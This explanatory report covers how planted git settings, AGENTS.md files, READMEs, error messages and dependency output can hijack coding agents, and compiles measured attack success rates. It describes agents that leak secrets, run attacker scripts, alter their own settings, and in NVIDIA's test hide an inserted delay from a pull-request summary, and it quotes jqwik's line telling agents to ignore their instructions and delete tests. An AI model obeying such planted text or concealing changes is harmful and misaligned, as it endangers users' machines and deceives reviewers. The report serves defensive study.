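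In that variant, the victims did clone the repository. The hook was in an ordinary project folder, which Git copies when cloning. Git runs hooks from such a folder only if its local settings point there. Cloning alone therefore doesn't activate a repository's hooks, but a victim can still activate one by running an install script or following setup instructions.

Using an agent would not have made the Dropbox test any safer. If the candidate had asked one to create the branch and commit the review, Git would have run the same hooks. A person or classifier checking the agent's commands would have seen a request to make a commit, with no sign that a download would follow.

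### GitSpawn

The job seeker avoided harm by not running any Git commands in the folder, but coding agents run them automatically. When a session starts, the harness typically uses Git to check which branch the project is on and which files have changed, then passes this information to the model. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight findings in seven agents, under the name GitSpawn, showing how these automatic commands can be exploited to run code.

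Git has a setting that speeds up work in large projects by naming a command for Git to run to find out what has changed. Git accepts this setting from the project's .git folder, so if the setting is hostile, an agent that checks the project's status starts the attacker's program. The program runs with all the user's privileges, outside the agent's sandbox, and without a request for approval.

The timing varied by agent. The program started before the user accepted the trust prompt in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, before the user logged in in Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build. In goose, it started when the user ran the agent's code-review command. According to the goose project's advisory, this happened with "no submitted prompt, no model call, no tool approval, no trust prompt".

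A plain clone is harmless here because Git doesn't transfer the sender's local settings when someone clones or updates a repository. Those settings are included when the .git folder is shared in a zip file, on a shared drive, through a syncing service or on a USB stick. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* that all of Manifold's demonstrations used a zip file. The Dropbox test shows that at least one fake recruiter has sent a project as a zip file.

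This reassurance applies to GitSpawn, not to every flaw in how agents use Git. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) warns against confusing the GitSpawn flaw with a separate defect in Claude Code that an attacker could exploit through a cloned repository. Anthropic fixed that defect in June 2026.

### Which agents have fixes

News reports differ on which agents were still vulnerable on the day of publication. Blake includes Codex. The Hacker News, citing OpenAI's records, says version 0.131.0 fixed the command-line program, and that version was already out when Datadog wrote about it in early August. Manifold's count of four open findings also supports OpenAI's account, because Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second path in Claude Code make four without Codex.

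The table combines the versions that The Hacker News lists with the vendors' responses as paddo describes them. The open entries are based on Manifold's retests of 1 September.

| Agent | State in September 2026 | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 | Published an advisory |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0; desktop versions also fixed | Published three vulnerability records |
| Cursor | Fixed | Closed the report as a duplicate; paddo found no advisory |
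| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed by 2.1.196 | Closed the report as a duplicate |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Open in 2.1.252 | Closed the report as a duplicate of an internal ticket |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 | Accepted the report |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had classed as "informative" |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 | Did not assess the report after six contacts |

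Claude Code's startup fix still seems to work. A harmless script did not run when paddo tested version 2.1.259, although the test covered only the mode in which Claude Code answers a single request and exits. A 28 September article by Digital Matters advises using at least version 2.1.265 and still describes the cloud review path as unresolved, but its phrase "nine days on" suggests that it checked around 10 September. Vendors may have closed any of the open paths since then, so a developer who uses one of these agents should install the current release. The release notes may not show whether a path is closed. Paddo found no mention of Git or the trust prompt in Claude Code's entries for the versions that contained the startup fixes.

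Five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so other people had found the same holes. The underlying problem was known by March 2022, when a researcher named Justin Steven described how this Git setting could be abused. By then, VS Code had stopped running Git in folders that the user had not yet trusted. Developers of coding agents later built tools that again ran Git in untrusted folders.

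Anthropic fixed this problem more than once. The security company Sonar had found that Claude Code checked the project's status before showing its trust prompt. Version 2.0.34, from November 2025, moved the check to after the prompt, and a later version fixed a related problem that Sonar had noticed. Manifold then found that the original behaviour had returned in a version from June 2026. According to Paddo, this happened because Claude Code now neutralises the dangerous setting each time it calls Git, so every new feature that calls Git needs the same protection. The cloud review command, added after Sonar's report, was vulnerable through a different Git setting, which Manifold has not named. OpenAI's three records likewise concern three separate settings.

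VS Code runs no Git commands until the user trusts the folder, which covers all the settings, including any that nobody has thought of yet. This gives no protection after the user agrees, but neutralising the setting still helps then. An agent that did both would be better protected than one that relied on either alone.

Users have fewer options than vendors. A safeguard that Git's developers added in 2022 doesn't stop this attack. When the security vendor grith tested it on a folder with a hostile setting, the program still ran, and only blanking the setting in the Git command itself prevented it. Changing one's own global Git settings doesn't work either, as Digital Matters explains, because a project's local settings override them. Manifold advises anyone who receives a project as files to read the local settings file in the .git folder before starting an agent there, and to treat any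 entry that names a program as something that could run. A candidate can also ask the recruiter for a repository address and clone the repository, but this protects only against GitSpawn and ready-made Git hooks.

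## Project files that tell the agent what to do

Suppose the job candidate clones the web shop from a server, uses a fully updated agent and finds no hooks, tasks or helper programs in the folder. No program starts when the session opens, but the agent still reads the stranger's text, which may lead the model to generate a request to run a command.

Text from a stranger's repository reaches the model in two ways. The harness loads instruction files automatically, usually before the developer's request. The agent reads the rest, such as the README, code comments and error messages, while it works. These two kinds of text can influence a model for different reasons.

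### Instruction files

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes agents' trust in project instruction files as part of the design. An agent that ignored its project's instruction file would be less useful to the team that wrote the file.

Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* found that VS Code adds AGENTS.md to its AI chat automatically. In the company's demonstration, a harmless-looking file led the agent to email internal data to someone outside the organisation.

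Instruction files also stay in the context window longer than other text. According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026), a sentence from the README may drop out when the harness summarises a long conversation, but the contents of AGENTS.md survive. Vaughan adds that developers expect to find the file in a repository and rarely review it as closely as the settings for automated builds.

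An instruction file stays in the project between sessions. In a later article, Vaughan (2026) summarises *Bad Memory*, a July 2026 paper by Gadgil, Alexander, Sunku and Roesner of the University of Washington. The paper tested Claude Code and Codex with four models and found that attacks succeeded more often when the text was planted beforehand, in instruction files or in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, than when it arrived from outside. The most capable models refused to carry out the planted instruction but left it in place, so the next session would load it again.

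A model may also read an instruction file as evidence of what the user is allowed to do. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, cites a demonstration in which security engineers used a CLAUDE.md file to get Claude Code to help bypass a login and copy a password database. The institute suspects that agents treat these files leniently even when the files come from an untrusted source.

Codex can run unattended in automated pipelines, where it doesn't ask for approval of each command. Backslash, a security company, found that in this mode Codex followed AGENTS.md before starting on the user's task. Backslash used this to steal credentials in a demonstration.

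According to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), a single AGENTS.md file can now give instructions to Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. Claude Code has read the file since September 2026 if the project has no CLAUDE.md.

### Text the agent meets while working

A README or an error message has no such standing, since the vendors' own ranking gives documents and tool outputs no authority. They influence an agent because they are relevant to its task. An agent that has to get a project running reads the README because the answer is probably there. An error message appears when the agent is stuck, and a good one names the fix. Programmers write error messages to be acted on, and an agent that ignored them would rarely finish a job.

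Much of this text comes from people other than the project's author. *Protestware for coding agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists material from dependencies that can end up in an agent's context: exception messages, deprecation warnings, a package's description, its README on the registry page, and comments in source code copied from elsewhere. An agent can therefore encounter a stranger's instructions even when the repository's own files are harmless.

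The person who writes the instructions need not be a programmer either. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, studied a customer's note that ended up in the failure message of an automated test. When an agent that sorted such failures received the message, one of the three open models tested acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reports that setup instructions planted in READMEs caused leaks in up to 85 percent of test cases.

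### Why a plausible setup step is harder to refuse

An open command to do damage is comparatively easy for a model to recognise. If a README asks the agent to send the user's passwords to an unknown address, the request has nothing to do with installing a web shop and resembles requests that models are trained to refuse. AI Now's researchers avoided such commands because they expected the agents' safeguards to flag them. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) describes the same pattern in a study of a planted AGENTS.md for Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents. The agents refused a short request to install a malicious package, but usually complied when the same request appeared in a set of ordinary-looking engineering guidelines.

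A malicious setup step can look like a normal part of the task. Legitimate projects often require users to run an initialisation command or a checking script, and the wording is the same whether the script is safe or not. To refuse a dangerous command, the model has to work out what it will do, which may depend on another file, a dependency or a server that the agent hasn't contacted yet. An agent that refused every setup step it couldn't fully trace would fail at many legitimate installations.

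Command approval has the same problem, because the developer or the classifier sees a request to run the project's setup command, which is what the developer asked for.

These observations come from different attacks on different agents, so they don't measure how much plausibility adds to an attack's chance of success. They do suggest that it helps, as do the cases in which researchers traced an attack from the planted text to its result.

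### A dependency that writes an AGENTS.md

NVIDIA's security testers wrote a small program that printed a greeting and depended on a library they had prepared. The project contained no hostile instruction file at the start. The testers then asked Codex to change the greeting, and Codex worked in an isolated environment without internet access. When the build ran the library, the library checked whether it was inside Codex's environment and wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project.

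Codex followed the new file, adding a five-minute delay to the start of the program and opening a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the project. The file also contained an instruction not to mention the delay, and the pull request summary left it out. The modified program that NVIDIA published still prints the old greeting, so the agent had not made the change the developer asked for.

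This attack works only if the attacker's code is already running in the project. NVIDIA reported it to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked how much risk it added beyond that of an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether a reviewer would notice the delay in the changed lines. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

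The instruction file still gave the attacker two advantages over using the library alone. The harmful change appeared as part of the agent's work on a task the developer had set, and the summary described only that task, so a reviewer has to read every changed line to find the delay. The change also left the isolated environment as part of the pull request, which the library could hardly have managed by itself without internet access.

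### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a real incident in which a customer's coding agent tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The company's software blocked the installation before any code ran. Company researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent was running, but nobody knows how the file got there.

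Weizman and Samet showed that a website could have put the file in Downloads, since a web page can save a file there and choose its name and contents. Forever says this needs no click and no permission. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that the news site BleepingComputer got a more mixed result when it tried the company's demonstration page. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, and Brave asked first. The test shows that a website can deliver a file this way, but not that the attacker did so.

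The researchers then gave the attacker's file to Codex. Codex follows such a file only in trusted folders, but the Downloads folder counts as one if the user has already worked in it. Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package in more than 90 percent of attempts, whatever task the researchers set. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

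The settings that Codex changed apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in any folder would run the attacker's command. The model has to follow the planted text only once, because the changed settings would then run the command without any model needing to read anything.

Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, asking it to save a change that would send its requests, along with the user's login token, to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong, but it complied about half the time. The two percentages can't be used to compare the agents, because the files and the requested actions differed, though the researchers did find Claude Code much harder to fool.

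Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder works as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because browser makers warn users about known phishing pages, and agent makers could similarly choose not to load instruction files from a folder that websites can write to. Cornelißen also points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report also serves as advertising.

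The blocked installation is still important evidence because it shows someone using an instruction file against a real target. It may not be the only case. According to Forkast, a 2026 Check Point Research report documents attackers poisoning CLAUDE.md files.

A take-home test sent as an archive normally lands in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people start agents there to tidy up or to deal with a new download, and Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in that folder. A candidate could start one there to unpack a recruiter's file, and any AGENTS.md already in the folder would then apply, even though the folder isn't a repository.

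### A repository with no malicious code in it

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether an attacker could take over a developer's machine through a public repository that contained no malicious code. They published the result in June for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for reporting flaws in AI systems.

In one demonstration, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to use the program, which stops with an error message about a required one-time setup command. The agent runs that command. The setup script then fetches a value from outside the repository and executes it, which gives the attacker a live connection to the machine with all the developer's privileges. The developer sees two routine status messages.

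No step requires the agent to do anything unusual. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that Claude Code never chose to give an attacker access and was only trying "to fix an error". The harmful command is not in the repository, so scanning the files can't reveal it, and the attacker can replace it later without changing the project.

Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file looks innocent goes a little too far. The repository contains a script that executes whatever an outside server returns, and a careful reviewer who read it could object without knowing what the server would send. A developer who followed the same notes by hand would also have lost control of the machine. The agent makes the attack more likely to succeed because it works through the steps without the developer reading them. It is unclear how much more likely, because their account describes a successful attack but gives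 no success rate.

They warn that someone could spread such a link through a job posting, a tutorial or a chat message, but they cite no case of a recruiter doing this.

### Friendly Fire: a security review that runs the attacker's program

Some targets of fake recruiters avoided an attack by having an AI audit the code. But in July 2026, AI Now's researchers showed in a demonstration called Friendly Fire that an audit by a coding agent can itself start the attack.

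They took a copy of geopy, an open-source library that looks up geographical locations, and added a few files, including a malicious program. The library's own code didn't use the program, but the README recommended a script for checking the project's security, and that script started it. They then asked the agent, in one short sentence, to perform security testing on the folder. The agent read the README, inspected the script and the program, and judged both to be safe. It then ran them on the machine it was using for the test, without asking the user.

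The researchers changed no settings and used no hooks, MCP servers or other project configuration. They ran each agent in a mode where a classifier handles approvals, and the attack succeeded in these combinations:

| Agent | Program versions | Models | Approval mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
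| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

The files were designed for Sonnet 4.6 but worked on the other models without changes. In some runs, the newer models detected a problem but ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match its supposed source code. This is a worse sign than failing to detect the problem, because the agent had found a good reason to stop and still continued.

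The researchers also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the project contained prompt injections, and neither found any. They add that the answer depends on the model, the context and the wording of the question.

The AI Now Institute cautions that the attack may not always unfold as it did in the demonstration, because models don't respond identically every time and Anthropic or OpenAI may change their services. The researchers say they repeated it "numerous times, with success", but give no success rate. They stopped once the program had run, and did not try to break out of a sandbox or gain further privileges. They warn that other agents may also be vulnerable, but did not test them.

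Within those limits, the result matters to anyone who receives code from a recruiter. Having an agent audit the code is risky if it is allowed to run commands, because it can decide to run the project as part of the audit.

### jqwik: a maintainer who wanted agents to stop

An attacker, or someone playing one, wrote the text in all four cases, but Johannes Link was neither. Link maintains jqwik, a library for testing Java programs, and considers generative AI unethical. Version 1.10.0, which Link published on 25 May 2026, added a line to the output of every test run. The line told AI agents to disregard their instructions and delete all jqwik tests and code.

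The line disappeared from an ordinary terminal at once, so people using one did not see it, but logs and coding agents received it in full. According to Nesbitt, the user guide described this as a courtesy to human readers. Link hid nothing in the source code, where the new function's name described its purpose. A user noticed the line in a build log two days later, after an automatic update.

Accounts differ on how openly Link announced the change. Nesbitt wrote on 28 May that the release notes strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents, and quoted Link's description of the line as "openly communicated resistance". Snyk reports in *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) that the original notes did not mention the hidden behaviour and that Link revised them after the backlash. Nesbitt may have read the revised version.

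The line seems to have done little damage. Snyk describes a case in which Claude Code flagged the instruction, refused to act on it and traced it to the library. AI Now says that other agents failed to stop it, but gives no details. Link, the maintainer, writes in *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026) that the line was never meant to work as written and that there is no evidence it ever did. He soon released version 1.10.1, which asks agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results. The message appears unless the user chooses to hide it.

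Existing security tools were unlikely to catch it. Nesbitt explains that scanners look for things like network connections, file changes and disguised code, but this was a line of plain text. Checks on the package's origin would also have passed, because the rightful maintainer had released it in the normal way.

### Markers in NetworkManager and systemd

The maintainers of two Linux projects have used AGENTS.md for a milder purpose, to identify contributions that nobody had read before submitting them. Churchill (2026) describes both projects in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys*.

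NetworkManager handles network connections on Linux. One of its maintainers, Josephine Pfeiffer, added an instruction for bots to include an obscure word for a book thief in any commit message, review reply or similar text they write for the project. The project's automated checks look for that word. If it appears, an agent wrote the text, and the contributor probably didn't read it closely.

The maintainers of systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, ask an agent that changes the source code to put a note at the top of the README. The note contains a request that the contributor remove it to confirm that they have reviewed the change. If the note is still there when the contribution arrives, the maintainers can assume that no one reviewed the change.

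Neither project bans AI. Churchill observes that both markers, like an attack, depend on the file's author being able to steer the agent. An agent that ignored every instruction in a stranger's AGENTS.md would also ignore the markers.

### Who may instruct an agent in someone else's project

Whether these texts are prompt injections depends on what authority a project's author has over the agent. The developer who starts the agent decides what it should do and what it may access on the machine. The maintainers decide what their project accepts, so they can set conditions for merging a change, such as a format for commit messages or proof that a person has read the code.

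On that view, the systemd marker is a legitimate instruction to an agent preparing a contribution. It affects only the proposed change, and the contributor can see the note and remove it. NetworkManager's word is more doubtful, because it leads the contributor's agent to reveal something the contributor may not have wanted to disclose. Maintainers are entitled to ask who wrote a contribution, but it is less clear that they may get the answer from the contributor's tool without the contributor noticing. However, the request is in a file any contributor can read, and a project that requires people to understand what they submit can reasonably expect them to read that file.

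Whether an instruction in a project file is an injection depends on the user's task as much as on who wrote it. Someone might clone systemd only to study it, or to keep a private version with their own changes. The same line in AGENTS.md would then make the agent alter a README for the benefit of maintainers who will never receive the work. Those maintainers have no authority over this user's agent, so an instruction that was proper for a contributor becomes an injection here, though a harmless one.

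The same applies to the recruiter's web shop. A real employer can reasonably use an AGENTS.md to say which framework to use, how to run the tests and whether candidates may use AI at all. But sending a coding test does not give an employer authority over a candidate's passwords or the agent's settings, so even proof that the recruiter is genuine would not make every instruction in the file legitimate.

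A dependency's author is in an even weaker position to instruct an agent. A developer who installs jqwik agrees to run its code, but not to follow instructions in its output. Link could object to coding agents, say so in the documentation or stop publishing the library, but the tests Link told agents to delete belonged to the people who had written them. *Fed up with vibe coders, dev sneaks data-nuking prompt injection* calls the line a prompt injection, a term it defines by distinguishing a user's legitimate prompts from those of "unauthorized" third parties. The line fits that definition. Where an agent refused, as Claude Code did, the injection attempt failed.

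A developer who asks an agent to get a project running authorizes it to follow the README only on how to install the project. The setup step in 0DIN's demonstration and the security script in Friendly Fire both went beyond that. Both attacks also fit a narrower definition of prompt injection, which requires the model to follow malicious instructions. Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an attack on an agent was not a classic prompt injection because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website involved, and called it a "confused environment attack" instead. In 0DIN's and AI Now's cases, the model followed planted text, even though that text read like a helpful suggestion.

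Link's motives don't change the classification. Snyk accepts that the line was a protest and "not a real attack", but objects to the technique regardless of motive. A model that reads test output cannot check why someone wrote it, and the owner would lose the tests whatever the author intended.

Concealment is also a poor test of authority. The setup notes in 0DIN's repository were in plain view, and a team's legitimate AGENTS.md may go unread for months. Still, hiding a message from the user suggests that whoever wrote it expected the user to object, so it is useful evidence about authority when other evidence is missing. NVIDIA's planted file is the clearest example, since someone writing an honest coding guideline has no reason to keep a change out of the summary.

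An injection that does little harm is still an injection, though a less serious one. Forever's stand-in program only opened a calculator, but the text that led Codex to run it came from the attacker. The softened version of jqwik shows why whether text is an injection and how serious it is need to be judged separately. The library's author may ask agents not to use it, but asking them to ignore test results interferes with someone else's work. That request deletes nothing, but an agent that complied could let a broken program pass.

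## How often agents follow planted instructions

Demonstrations such as Friendly Fire show that an attack can work, but most give no success rate. Researchers measure the attack success rate by running an attack many times and calculating the share of runs in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Published rates for agents range from below 1 percent to above 90 percent. Both the models and the tests differ, so a rate means little without a description of the test.

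### What the rate leaves out

Researchers define a successful attack differently. In their main experiments, Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server, so it failed if the agent obeyed but sent the wrong file. In a second experiment they counted any attempt to call a function that would have leaked data. One agent, OpenDevin, found the target file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection, so the attack failed under the first definition but would have succeeded under the second. Kao and colleagues describe this as a gap in the agent's capability, not in its security. That is a fair judgement of the model, but a developer whose file stayed on the machine would reasonably count the sandbox as security.

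The rate also depends on what the agent is allowed to do without asking. Researchers who need thousands of runs usually let the agent execute every command without approval. A developer who reads each command before approving it might stop some of these attacks.

An attack success rate doesn't show whether the agent warned anyone. A leaked password counts the same whether or not the agent reports the leak, even though a report gives the user time to change the password. Some studies therefore publish an alert rate as well.

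Some tests replay a fixed set of prepared attacks, and a model can do well on them because its maker has trained it on similar ones. In other tests, an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the model does. Results from adaptive tests often include both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the usually much higher share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

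### README instructions that leak files

The 85 percent figure for leaks caused by READMEs comes from a March 2026 study by Kao and colleagues. They collected 500 README files from real GitHub projects, divided evenly among Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript, and added to each an instruction that would expose a private file. Three people checked that the additions looked plausible. For each experiment, the researchers drew 200 files at random, repeated the draw three times and averaged the results. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 in Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a whole computer and not just a code project.

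The 85 percent is the highest rate, not the average, and applies to that one agent and model. Some of the study's more detailed results come from only seven runs each. If an attack succeeds in six of seven runs, the observed rate is 86 percent, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 49 to 97 percent.

The researchers also tested Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, a small open OpenAI model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 150 runs each. The rates ranged from 46 to 79 percent, measured by counting function calls in a simulation. No data left a machine, so the results show that models from several companies would try to comply, but not how often a real attack would have worked. The study did not cover coding agents built into editors, such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

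Kao and colleagues also asked 15 people at a European university to review three READMEs each and mark any sentence that needed clarifying or removing. None of them identified the planted instruction. In about 7 percent of the questionnaires, the reader vaguely sensed that something was inappropriate but did not point to the right sentence. The researchers did not mention security, because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading. A job candidate who already suspects the recruiter might do better, but one who has only skimmed the README has little reason to feel reassured.

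Researchers had already reported success rates as high as 84 percent in 2025, when they used a test framework called AIShellJack to plant instructions in the rule files that guide Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Two newer benchmarks cover material outside a cloned folder. IssueTrojanBench tests attacks through issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page, and GitInject tests agents that work in automated pipelines.

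### How the user's request changes the result

Most such studies vary the attack and keep the user's request the same. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mainly varied the request instead. They took 20 well-known open-source projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and planted code that would send a secret to a server they controlled. They then gave an agent one of four tasks: set up the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. They worded each request four ways and gave the agent either no extra guidance, ordinary guidance files, or guidance files with added security rules. With two versions of the planted code, this made 1,920 runs. The agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, could take any action without asking for permission.

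This study mostly measured whether agents would run working code that the researchers had put in build and test files, or notice it and refuse. That is not prompt injection in the strict sense, which uses text meant to persuade a model. The results are still relevant to anyone who gives an agent a stranger's project, because a fake recruiter can use either method.

The table gives the results for each task, averaged over all wordings and types of guidance.

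| Task | Secret leaked | Agent gave a warning | Task completed | Completed without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

Zhu and colleagues describe this as a difference of up to 4.5-fold between tasks, but their figures for running tests and fixing bugs give a factor of 5.3. Either way, the user's choice of task had a large effect, even though the user did nothing careless and the planted code stayed the same.

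The rate for bug fixing is low because the agent inspects and changes selected parts of the code, which makes it less likely to execute the poisoned file. Vigilance doesn't explain the low rate, since the agent gave a warning in just over 1 percent of those runs. A developer can't rely on the low rate for a take-home test, because the candidate with the broken checkout page would probably also want the agent to do the riskier tasks of installing the project first and running the tests afterwards in the same session.

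### Why running tests is both risky and quiet

Running a project's tests executes its author's code, so the agent triggers a poisoned test file by doing exactly what the user asked. In Zhu and colleagues' runs without extra guidance, the agent opened the poisoned file in 86 percent of the setup runs and 72 percent of the test runs. Among the runs where it opened the file, the secret leaked in 26 percent of setup runs and 51 percent of test runs. The agent gave a warning in 36 percent of those setup runs and 11 percent of those test runs. The researchers conclude that the agent treats build settings as something to check and test files as something to run.

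Their example is two runs on axios, a popular JavaScript library. When the agent had to set up the project, it read the manifest, recognised a suspicious install script and warned the user before running anything. When it had to run the tests, it mistook a poisoned support file for a normal part of the test setup, executed it, and went on fixing and rerunning the tests without comment.

Based on the same figures, when the agent had not opened the file, the secret leaked in about half of the setup runs but only about 27 percent of the test runs. Leaks were therefore less common during setup, and more common during testing, when the agent had read the file first. The groups are small, with roughly 22 and 44 runs, and an agent that never opened a test file may not have got as far as running the tests. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation and suggests that making an agent read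 files before it runs them would not be enough to prevent leaks.

An agent's warning may also come too late. Adding security rules to the guidance files raised the alert rate from about 10 percent to 15 percent, but the secret still leaked in 22.3 percent of runs with those rules, compared with 22.6 percent of runs without any guidance. In some runs the agent noticed the attack while the code was running or afterward. A language model, GPT-4o, judged which runs contained a warning. Two people checked 192 of its decisions and disagreed with six, but their overall alert rate was the same.

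### Why vague requests lower the rate

Zhu and colleagues collected real requests to coding agents from social media and sorted them by style. A very short, indirect request that omitted most details led to a leak in 20.5 percent of runs, compared with 25.8 percent for the standard wording. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the guidance files, the odds of a leak were about 29 percent lower.

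The paper gives two conflicting explanations. In one passage, the researchers suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and find the poisoned files. In another, they say that the agent "simply does less". The results support the second explanation. With the short requests, the agent opened the poisoned file slightly less often, gave fewer warnings and completed 54.7 percent of its tasks, compared with 62.3 percent with the standard requests. In one pair of runs, the agent made 52 tool calls and ran six test commands with the standard request. With the short one, it made 37 tool calls, ran two test commands and stopped before it reached the tests that contained the planted code.

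A vague request is therefore not a useful precaution. The agent completed the task without a leak in 40.5 percent of runs with short requests and 42.5 percent with standard ones, so short requests reduced the amount of finished work without increasing the share of tasks completed safely.

The effect may not be real either. The researchers chose the three styles for the main experiment because their results had differed most from those of the standard wording in a preliminary test on part of the same benchmark. Choosing styles this way tends to exaggerate differences. The result for the short style (p = 0.036) also would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for comparing three styles with the standard wording. The other two styles showed no clear effect. The difference between tasks is much larger and doesn't have this problem.

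### The same model in different agents

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment, without guidance files, using other combinations of agent and model. Running tests was the riskiest task in all of them, but the rates varied widely:

| Agent and model | Leak when setting up | Leak when running tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 41.9% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 13.1% |
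| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% | 12.2% |

Codex and OpenCode used the same model, but the success rate for the test-running task was more than three times as high in Codex. Success rates therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and quoting one for the model alone is misleading. The figures don't explain the difference. OpenCode may have handled the files more safely or run fewer of the tests. It evidently didn't warn users more often, because its alert rate for that task was only 2.5 percent, lower than Codex's.

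The confidence intervals in this study are probably too narrow because the researchers' statistical model ignored which project each run belonged to. Most of the rates for a single task are based on hundreds of runs, but all the runs come from the same 20 projects, and an agent that runs one project's poisoned tests is likely to run them again when the wording changes slightly. The gap between running tests and fixing bugs is large enough that wider intervals would hardly matter, but the small differences between wordings are much less certain.

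### What the makers of newer models report

The models in these studies are no longer their makers' best. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which produced the 85 percent figure, is several generations old. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 were still available in July 2026, when AI Now used them for Friendly Fire, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Anthropic says one of them, Sonnet 5, resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

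Anthropic and OpenAI publish results from a benchmark run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan holds public competitions in which people write prompt injections against leading models, then selects attacks that worked on several of them. The scenarios cover coding, other tool use and control of a graphical desktop. The main figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

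Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives that chance as 1.0 percent overall and 0.3 percent in the coding scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5 percent overall for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's card also lists Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2 percent and most other companies' models between 24 and 53 percent. The Gemini result should not be applied to the newer Gemini 4. When Google released Gemini 3, its model card described better resistance to prompt injection but gave no absolute success rates, as VentureBeat pointed out.

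These percentages are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's result is for a version with safeguards on, while Anthropic turned off its protections against prompt injection but kept the filters that block dangerous requests. The two sets of attacks also differ slightly. More importantly, nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. Anthropic leaves out models targeted in the competitions, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it.

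OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23 percent. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks, and OpenAI uses the same approach to train its models. One would expect a high score when training and testing are so similar, so the result is weaker evidence that the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, and its card includes two adaptive tests for coding. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker by training it for longer on more varied attacks. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding probes, which check what a tool returns for signs of an injection before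 the model acts on it. All results are for models that reason before answering.

| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker, with probes: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
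| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

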